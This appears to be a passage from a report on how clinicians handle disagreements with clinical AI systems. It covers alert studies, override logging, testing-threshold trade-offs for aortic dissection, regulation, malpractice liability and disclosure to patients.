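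The interruptions were frequent. At the start, the system's first response in at least one category was red in 45% of the AI group's visits. By the end this had fallen to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians who never saw the alerts, so clinicians seem to have learned from the alerts to avoid some problems. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with alerts and 13.0 without. An extra three minutes may be worthwhile for fewer errors, but in a crowded clinic it also makes other patients wait longer.

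Having to acknowledge a pop-up was not enough to change what clinicians did. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first it was 35–40% in both groups, so showing the alerts had made almost no difference. Penda then fixed slow responses, appointed colleagues as coaches, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with others'. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was also much smaller in the first month, at 4.3%, and could be due to chance.

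Rewarding clinicians for resolving red alerts is risky because some alerts are wrong. One clinician complained that prescribing an injection set off a red alert even though they had recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. A clinician with a target to meet might switch to tablets to clear the alert. The colours that remained at the end of a visit were informative but far from perfect.

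| Share of visits with an error, by final colour | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

When the alert showed green for the diagnosis, there was still about a one-in-five chance that the clinician had made an error, so green shouldn't count as clearance to go ahead. The colour carried no useful information about the choice of tests, which is a good reason not to use an alert like this to decide which test would settle a disagreement.

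The safety reports include a case much like the one in this reference. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the group without alerts. The system, running silently in that group, had raised several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen also died in the AI group, early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on screen. Nobody can know whether a visible alert would have saved either patient. Penda's reviewers found no case where the advice caused harm, but they reviewed only the 12 incidents that staff had reported.

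Penda at first considered checking the plan when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained it to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. A hold on the anticoagulant should therefore appear before the clinician tells the patient to expect the drug.

### A safety net in German breast screening

Interruptions were much rarer in PRAIM, a study of AI in Germany's national breast screening programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) compared 260,739 women screened with AI support to 201,079 screened without it. Two radiologists read each woman's images, and in the AI group at least one of them used software from the German company Vara.

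The safety net resembles the commit-then-reveal procedure described earlier. The radiologist reads the images first. If the radiologist finds nothing suspicious but the software rates the images as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the location marked. The radiologist must then accept or reject it. (The software also labels more than half of the examinations "normal" in the worklist, so for those the radiologist sees its view first.)

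| Safety net in the AI group | Number |
|---|---|
| Examinations the software rated highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Alerts shown | 2,233 |
| Alerts accepted | 1,077 |
| Women recalled after an accepted alert | 541 |
| Cancers found in those women | 204 |

The software showed a safety-net alert in about one examination in 117. Radiologists changed their decision in 48% of these cases, and there was one cancer for every 11 alerts. Examinations with an alert took a median of 99 seconds to read, compared with 30 seconds for those the software had not classified. Because alerts are rare, the extra minute adds little to the total workload.

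The second radiologist might have noticed some of the 204 cancers anyway, so screening would not necessarily have missed them all. The count also excludes any cancers behind the 1,156 rejected alerts. In the British study of arbitration, experienced readers dismissed most of the AI tool's correct warnings about later cancers, so some of these rejections were probably mistakes.

Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, after statistical adjustment, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison wasn't randomized, and Vara employees co-wrote the paper. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding more of them may lead to some unnecessary treatment.

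PRAIM's alert rate can't simply carry over to emergency care. Suppose 40 people with chest pain arrive each day, 18% of them set off the disagreement alarm, and 0.5% have a dissection, as in the earlier invented figures. That makes about seven alarms a day and one dissection every five days. Even if the alarm caught every dissection, there would be 36 alarms for each one, and clinicians may soon dismiss them without considering them. Interrupting only for disagreements that change the next step would remove some of the false alarms, and a shorter check, such as one question to the patient, would reduce the time spent on the rest.

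### What cardiologists say they would do

Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, studied disagreement in PROTEUS, a British trial of software that reads stress echocardiograms for signs of coronary disease. In the group whose cardiologists received the software's report, the cardiologist and the software agreed in 512 of 854 cases and disagreed in 113. The software rejected another 222 scans because of poor image quality.

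The paper gives the agreement rate as 60%, but this counts rejected scans as failures to agree. Among the 625 scans that both the cardiologist and the software classified as positive or negative, agreement was 82%. Most of that agreement was on healthy-looking scans, and kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, was only about 0.30. The cardiologist reported disease that the software did not in 77 cases, and the software reported disease that the cardiologist did not in 36, but these counts don't show which was right.

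Disagreement was more common in patients with high blood pressure, diabetes or known coronary disease, but none of these links remained when the researchers analyzed the factors together. If the links are real, the extra tests would mostly go to patients who already have substantial health problems. The software used only the images, so checking the patient's history might resolve some disagreements without a new test.

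Mahdavi and colleagues also asked 61 British cardiologists what they would do if an AI tool contradicted them. Most commonly, they said they would order more investigations. Others would seek a second opinion or review the patient's other data, and only a few would do nothing. This was an online survey about imagined cases and AI tools in general, and a cardiologist with a full clinic might behave differently.

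The clinicians' stated cut-offs are odd. If the AI tool found disease that they had not, they would need to be 65% confident in their own view, on average, to take no further action. If that confidence is a probability, it leaves a 35% chance of coronary disease, which is far too high to ignore. They may have meant "confidence" more loosely, but a hospital would still be unwise to use such a figure as its rule for when to stop testing.

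### The cost of testing every disagreement

Further investigation is a sensible first response to a single disagreement, but investigating every disagreement would be expensive. Mahdavi and colleagues estimate that if false positives rose by one percentage point across the UK's 61,000 stress echocardiograms a year, 610 people would have unnecessary investigations, at a cost of about £1.4 million. In 4.2% of PROTEUS cases, the software indicated disease and the clinician did not. Investigating that share nationwide would mean about 2,600 extra investigations a year, costing nearly £6 million at the same cost per person. Some would find real disease, and the researchers' figures put the cost of a missed case at about £1,900 more than that of a correctly diagnosed one. But patients without disease would face the worry and risk of further tests without benefit.

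Thokala and colleagues modelled a typical British hospital that sees 3,281 people a year with possible symptoms of an acute aortic syndrome, such as dissection, of whom only eight or nine have one.

| Who gets the scan | Scans a year | Cases missed a year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score above 1 | 275 | 5.0 |
| Risk score above 1, or a score of 1 with a positive D-dimer | 1,085 | 0.6 |
| Everyone | 3,290 | 0 |

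Scanning everyone instead of following the middle strategy would take about 2,200 more scans to find 0.6 more cases. At the model's assumed cancer risk of 0.15% per scan, those extra scans would eventually cause about three cancers. Missing an aortic syndrome is usually worse than causing a cancer that may appear years later, so the two numbers can't be compared one for one. Still, finding so few extra cases at that risk makes scanning a poor response to every disagreement.

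The middle strategy, based on the Canadian guideline, is close to the plan for the 58-year-old. Thokala and colleagues estimate that such a hospital now performs 298 scans a year, and this strategy would still require three to four times as many. If clinicians first excluded patients who they thought had no chance of having the condition, it would require 465 scans a year. The clinician's judgement is therefore useful even when the AI system is the better diagnostician, although nobody knows how accurate these exclusions are.

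The opposite objection is that the invented threshold of 1.9% is far too high. Thokala and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that counted only health, not cost, and put the testing threshold for the scan at 0.03%. With that threshold, both the clinician and the AI system would scan immediately. A D-dimer would be pointless because even a negative result would leave their estimates, 0.05% and 0.26%, above the threshold.

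That threshold may be right for one patient when the scanner is free. It is much harder to defend as a rule for a whole department, where a scan that will almost certainly not find a dissection can delay the scan of a patient who needs it more.

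## Overriding the AI and recording why

If ordering a scan for every disagreement is a poor policy, clinicians will sometimes go ahead without the test the AI system recommended. A recorded override is a clinician's decision to act against the AI system's output, logged with the reason. The next clinician can read the log to learn what happened, the hospital can use it to find faults in the model or in its own practice, and it may end up as evidence in court. Research on overrides comes mostly from real hospital care, but it covers older alerts, many of which follow fixed rules. Research on liability comes from volunteers who read invented cases.

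### What to write down

The entry below continues the chest-pain case with invented times and events. The clinician has asked the patient about the pain and rerun the AI system with the answer, but still disagrees with the system about the scan.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data seen | Copy of the record at 14:02: triage note, history, examination, first blood results |
| AI system | Version 4.2, instructions of 3 March, average of ten runs |
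| Clinician's first assessment, 14:04 | Coronary syndrome 60%, benign cause 34%, embolism 5%, dissection 1%. Plan: anticoagulant now |
| AI system's first assessment, 14:04 | Coronary syndrome 45%, benign cause 30%, embolism 20%, dissection 5%. Plan: scan the aorta first |
| Point of disagreement | Whether to scan before the anticoagulant (testing threshold 1.9%). Only the AI system used "abrupt tearing pain" from the triage note |
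| Check, 14:08 | Patient says the pain built up over an hour and felt like pressure. Clinician now at 0.6%. AI system, in a new session with this answer, at 3% |
| Action, 14:11 | Anticoagulant, no scan |
| Reason | "Patient describes gradual pressure, not sudden tearing pain. Dissection below the threshold for a scan." |
| Outcome at 30 days | Alive. Blood tests and angiogram showed a heart attack. Nobody scanned the aorta |

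The software can fill in almost all of the override record, so the clinician types only the patient's answer, the new estimate and the reason. A good reason names something another person could check. For example, a reviewer could check "gradual pressure" by asking the patient again, but "clinical judgement" gives them nothing to check.

The AI system's second estimate is odd because the patient's answer should have brought both parties' estimates down to 0.6%. In the earlier calculation, the triage line explained the whole gap between them. Perhaps the system gave the old triage line more weight than the new answer. A reviewer can investigate this only because the record contains both of the system's estimates, the data behind them and the model version.

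The outcome is the field most likely to stay empty, because the clinician has moved on to other patients by the time it is known. After 30 days, the software should look up deaths, return visits and later scans and fill it in. It should also record if nobody scanned the aorta, because surviving for a month doesn't prove that the patient had no dissection.

Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can't get you out of a medical malpractice claim*, which takes the malpractice insurer's side, also advises practitioners to note why they agreed or disagreed with the software and what they did next. This is commercial advice, not research, but recording the reasons for agreement is sensible when the AI system's output has changed the clinician's plan.

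### How often clinicians override alerts

Drug-safety alerts appear when a prescription conflicts with something in the record, such as an allergy or another drug. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts.

Establishing whether those overrides were mistakes is harder, because someone has to read the charts. Nanji, Slight and colleagues did this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians had overridden 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and reviewers judged about 53% of a sample of those overrides appropriate. At that rate, roughly a quarter of all the alerts ended in an override that the reviewers would consider inappropriate.

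Approval rates varied widely by type of alert. Reviewers approved of 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% of overrides of advice about patients with poor kidney function. Many recorded allergies are old or mild reactions, so ignoring those alerts is often reasonable. A hospital that tried to lower its overall override rate would also push clinicians to obey allergy alerts, which would mostly do no good.

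Inappropriate overrides seem to increase the risk of harm to patients. In *Prospective evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support over-rides in the intensive care unit* (2018), Wong and colleagues judged about 82% of overrides appropriate. Actual or potential harm from the drug was about six times as common after the inappropriate ones. Reviewers who knew that a patient had been harmed may have been more likely to call the override inappropriate, so the true ratio could be smaller.

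Sepsis alerts are closer to the chest-pain case because they estimate whether a patient has a dangerous condition. *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* (Henry et al., 2022) examines a machine-learning system called TREWS at five American hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those.

Clinicians can be right to override an AI system frequently. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic records, at a Michigan hospital. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A clinician who dismissed every alert without reading it would have been right 88% of the time but would have ignored every septic patient the model found. The share of appropriate overrides is therefore a poor measure of how carefully clinicians consider alerts.

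Clinicians may also be predisposed to reject a conflicting view. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 50.8% said they trusted the tool when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. False alarms probably explain part of this, since only 18.5% thought they were rare enough to be acceptable. But a radiologist who trusts a tool only when it agrees gets little from it, and recording "I disagree with the AI" would then describe a habit more than a reason for the override.

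### Menus, free text and routine clicks

A menu of reasons is quick to use and easy to count, but a few vague options tend to account for most answers. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found 177 different menu options at ten American sites. One site offered three and another 100, and some options had nothing to do with drug interactions. Three categories accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor the patient, the interaction wasn't clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Each may be true, but a reviewer can't learn from any of them which fact about the patient made the alert wrong.

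Free-text override comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to put on a menu. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues examined 120 alert rules on which clinicians had left at least ten comments, and found that 62 of the rules were broken. The comments revealed software faults that ordinary testing had missed. Counting the comments on each rule didn't help find the broken ones. Searching for irritated words worked much better, and 16 of the 20 rules ranked highest by this search were faulty.

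The main objection to requiring a reason for an override is that clinicians soon give one by routine. A clinician who sees the same box 20 times a day learns which option closes it fastest, or types a full stop. The hospital then collects thousands of entries that don't explain why clinicians overrode the AI. Worse, it has a legal record in which a physician claims to have weighed risks they never considered.

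There is good evidence that having to record a reason can change what clinicians do. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports a randomized trial in 47 American primary care practices. In some practices, clinicians who prescribed an antibiotic for an illness that doesn't need one were asked to type a justification, which appeared in the patient's chart. If they left it blank, the chart showed "no justification given". Unnecessary prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in these practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices. After adjustment, asking for a justification accounted for a drop of about seven percentage points. Clinicians seem to have prescribed less because colleagues could read their justifications.

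In that trial, the computer was nearly always right, so the friction of overriding it pushed clinicians towards the better decision. But if the chest-pain clinician must write a sentence to disagree with the AI system and can agree with one click, the form will push them towards agreeing even when the system is wrong. Agreeing should therefore require a sentence too. For example, a clinician who drops the planned anticoagulant and orders a scan because of the AI system's view should have to write a sentence explaining why.

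Several design choices can keep the box from becoming a reflex:

- The software asks for a reason only when the disagreement changes the next step, so that a clinician sees the box a few times a week, not a few times an hour.
- A short menu specific to the disputed condition comes first, for example "finding not confirmed", "finding the AI lacks", "same facts, different weight" and "patient's preference". One line of free text then asks for the observation behind the choice.
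- "Will monitor" creates a timed reminder to do it. This makes the option useful to an honest clinician and less attractive as an escape.
- "No time now" is an acceptable answer, and the software asks again at the end of the shift. A late reason marked as late is better than a false one written on time.
- Clinicians hear when a comment has led to a repair.

A hospital can monitor how clinicians use the box for override reasons. If most answers are the same option, chosen within a second or two, they no longer provide information, and the hospital should change or remove the box. A language model could sort free-text reasons into categories afterwards, provided the original words stay in the record. This would give the hospital data it can count without making clinicians search a long menu.

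### What reviewed overrides can reveal

A single override rarely shows whether the clinician or the AI system was at fault. Patterns across many overrides are more informative if reviewers can see the model version, data and reasons for each one.

| Pattern in the overrides | Likely fault | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| They rise sharply after an update | Model or its instructions | Run the old and new versions on the same saved records |
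| Many reasons mention a finding the AI system lacked | Record or data feed | Look for where the finding gets lost |
| The AI system's estimate hardly moves after a correction | Model | Remove the disputed finding and run the case again |
| One clinician overrides far more than colleagues with similar patients | Clinician, or a clinician who knows something the others don't | Have colleagues review the cases without names |
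| Clinicians accept the AI system's probability but still reject the test | Threshold | Compare the probabilities at which they accept and reject |

Suppose clinicians in the chest-pain department regularly accept that a patient has a 3% chance of dissection and still decline the scan, but order it for patients at 5%. Their testing threshold is in effect about 4%, while the software uses 1.9%. Retraining the model wouldn't help, because the clinicians already accept its probabilities. The department should instead ask whether the software underestimates the scan's burden or whether its clinicians worry too little about missed dissections. As the tuberculosis studies showed, the threshold clinicians use in practice isn't necessarily the right one.

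The override rate may fall because the model has improved or because clinicians have stopped questioning its recommendations. The reviewers should therefore review some accepted recommendations as well as overrides, especially recommendations that led a clinician to abandon a first assessment.

It helps if reviewers judge the reason before they learn the outcome. When the true probability of dissection is 0.6%, going ahead without a scan is a good decision under the department's threshold, but about one in 170 such patients will still have a dissection. A reviewer who already knows the patient died will find it very hard to see the decision as reasonable, and clinicians who expect that kind of review will write their reasons defensively.

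### Why outcomes can mislead

It is hard to judge overrides by what happened to the patients, because the decision whether to override affects both what happens and what anyone finds out.

In an invented example, the AI system gives each of 400 patients about a 5% chance of aortic dissection. Clinicians accept its advice for 300 of them and scan the aorta, finding 15 dissections. They override it for the other 100, whose risk they estimate at 1%, but four of these patients also have a dissection. One collapses in the department, and a scan reveals the tear. Another goes to a different hospital, and two die at home with "heart attack" on the death certificate. The first hospital's log therefore contains only one dissection in 100 overrides, which matches the clinicians' estimate even though the true rate was 4%.

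Better follow-up would find the patient who went elsewhere. The cause of the two deaths at home may stay unknown without an autopsy, so reviewers should treat any unexplained death after an override as a possible missed dissection.

Treatment can also make a correct alert look like a false alarm. If a sepsis alert leads to early antibiotics, the patient may recover before meeting the usual definition of sepsis. A model trained on such records may learn to give low scores to the patients that alerts helped most. The same could happen with chest pain if a hospital trained a model to predict deaths from dissection using records of flagged patients whom surgeons had saved.

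Comparing patients whose clinicians accepted an alert with patients whose clinicians rejected it doesn't solve this either. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment, the first group's death rate was 18.7% lower in relative terms. Faster treatment may well explain part of the difference. But clinicians confirm an alert quickly when the illness is obvious or the ward is quiet, and either could affect survival in ways that the adjustment misses.

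Randomization avoids most of this. Penda's system in Nairobi ran for all clinicians but showed its alerts to only half of them, so the researchers knew what it would have advised the other half. A hospital could do the same with the synthesis view. It could also randomize who gets the scan among patients whose probability is almost exactly at the threshold, since the choice makes very little difference to them on average. That would need an ethics review and the patients' consent, and it would provide no evidence about patients far from the threshold.

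### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Under Article 14, those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Both the maker and the organisation using the system must generally keep the logs for at least six months.

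These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under other EU rules, as many medical devices do. The chest-pain system could fall under either date, depending on what its maker says it is for.

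The Act doesn't require clinicians to record why they overrode the system. The logs it requires cover the system's operation, so a hospital could comply without knowing why its staff reject the advice. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short. The British breast-screening study needed 39 months of follow-up to count the cancers that arbitrators had rejected, and lawsuits can arrive years after treatment. Hospitals that want to learn from overrides will have to record more than the Act requires and keep it longer, with proper protection for patients' data.

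US law approaches the matter by asking whether the software is a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports a health professional's decisions isn't a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information about the patient or general medical knowledge.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
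- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

*Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA revised it in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. The guidance recommends giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the software works, the data and studies behind it, and any missing patient information, so that they can review the basis for its recommendations. Software for urgent decisions has more difficulty meeting the conditions because a clinician in a hurry can't review much. A system that estimates the chance of dissection minutes before an emergency drug order may well count as a device.

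With a language model, the fourth condition does not guarantee that a clinician can override the software intelligently, because the clinician could review a clear explanation that played no part in producing the 5%.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. Such a framework wouldn't cover all the AI in hospitals, since the agency regulates only software that counts as a device.

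### How jurors judge a doctor who disagreed

A clinician who overrides an AI system and turns out to be wrong may face a lawsuit in which the system's warning is used as evidence. In a randomized study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues tested how people would react. They presented more than 1,300 US adults with cases in which a radiologist was accused of missing an abnormality, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). The radiologist missed either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, from which the patient died.

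*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported that when the AI system had flagged an abnormality the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the system had missed the abnormality too. Bernstein warned that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI. The two percentages alone don't show how much the AI's flag mattered, since many people will side with a badly injured patient whatever the software did.

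Participants were more forgiving when they learned how often the AI system was wrong. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) also reports that such data reduced perceived liability. Overriding a warning is much stronger evidence of negligence when the system is usually right than when it often raises false alarms. In the invented chest-pain department, 35 of every 36 alarms would be false even if the system caught every dissection. A jury that hears only about the one correct alarm will think the system is far more accurate than it is. A hospital that keeps its calibration results and alarm counts can show the jury how often the alarms are false.

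These experiments probably exaggerate some effects. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before deciding, and most disputes end before a jury sees them. The experiments also used cases where the AI system was right. Radiologists don't get sued for correctly ignoring a false alarm, so jurors never see the overrides that spared patients a needless scan.

In a related study in *Nature Health* (2026), Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking the AI results could reduce malpractice risk and improve jurors' view of whether a doctor had met the duty of care, as Bettelheim also reported. Going back to the chest-pain patient at 14:08 is that kind of check, and it is in the log. But none of these experiments seems to have tested whether a written reason helps. It might persuade jurors that the physician took the warning seriously, or it might give the patient's lawyer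 a sentence to attack.

Some physicians who reject an AI system's advice are more exposed to liability than others. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia and colleagues, 2021) reports a study in which participants judged a physician who consults an AI system about the chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The system recommends either the standard dose or an unusual one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeats the study in the United States and extends it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows participants' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how reasonable the physician's decision was.

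| AI advice and physician's decision | US public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for German physicians who judged the accepted unusual dose, but its other figures imply 6.07.)

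In all three groups, participants gave the lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to give standard care, and so departed from both the AI system and ordinary practice. When the advice was unusual, accepting and rejecting it earned similar ratings. Tacconelli and colleagues call those ratings statistically equivalent, but their test allowed a difference of half a standard deviation, about 0.8 points. That is more than the 0.71 points by which Americans marked down the physician who rejected standard care, so the finding of equivalence does not rule out a difference that large. They also excluded more than two-fifths of participants, mostly for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

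The chest-pain clinician's legal exposure depends on whether scanning first would be standard care. If most emergency physicians would scan a patient with sudden tearing pain, skipping the scan against the AI system's advice is the most exposed of the four positions. Once the patient has described gradual pressure, giving the anticoagulant may be standard, in which case the clinician is rejecting unusual advice. The log entry recording that description could therefore be the most important one.

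### Who should carry the risk

Fear of blame could push clinicians to obey the AI system or to order tests they think unnecessary. *Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) describes a paper in which Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors, argues that clinicians face allegations of negligence if they reject sound advice and are the easiest party to sue if they follow bad advice. In England and Wales, courts have held that software on its own isn't a "product" under the main product liability law, so that law may give an injured patient little recourse against the maker.

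Contracts can also shift risk to doctors. Bettelheim reports that in an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The clinician's right to overrule the tool sounds like a protection for patients, but here it also protected the developer.

On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy of seeking laws that protect physicians who decline to use an AI tool or to follow its recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants vendors to bear liability for defective products, carry adequate insurance and disclose performance data. It wants hospitals and others that require a particular tool to be responsible for the errors that result.

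The policy followed a liability brief in October. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also reports that the brief criticises contract terms that make customers cover a vendor's losses. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) summarises the principle as holding each party accountable according to its authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm.

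That principle is reasonable, and an override log would help apply it. If the log shows that the AI system never received the kidney results, the fault may lie with the hospital's data feed. If it shows that the system gave a clear warning and the clinician didn't check it, the clinician has more to explain. But the AMA represents physicians, and a law that protected every refusal to follow AI advice would also protect the careless ones. Protecting clinicians who checked the disputed fact and recorded a reason would be easier to defend. These are still proposals, and Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist.

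### Telling the patient

Very little research shows what happens when clinicians tell patients that an AI system disagreed. The closest study is Shannon's (2026) *In online experiment, AI disagreement increased perceived laziness and uncertainty*. Participants took part in a stress-management session with a doctor simulated by a language model, and they saw the doctor as lazier and less certain when an AI disagreed. A real physician at the bedside of a patient in pain might get a very different reaction. Still, the result suggests that disclosure can reduce some of a patient's trust in a clinician, which gives clinicians a motive to keep quiet.

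The law mostly covers disclosing that an AI system was used, not that it disagreed with the clinician. Once the EU AI Act's postponed duties apply, organisations that use the high-risk systems it lists to help make decisions about people will have to tell those people they are doing so. That wouldn't oblige the chest-pain clinician to mention the 5%. General rules on informed consent might require it if a reasonable patient would want to know about the risk of a dissection and the option of a scan before taking the drug.

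The patient needs to hear about the risk and the option of a scan. The clinician could describe both in plain terms and mention that a second assessment rated a tear more likely. Saying "the computer disagrees with me" invites a frightened person to choose between two authorities, and some will assume that the machine can't be wrong. If the patient would want the scan at either the clinician's or the AI's estimate of the risk, the clinician should order it, and there is no longer an override to record.

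Many patients will find out about the disagreement anyway, because patients in the United States can usually read their clinical notes online. It is better for them to hear about it before getting the drug than to read about it in the notes a week later.
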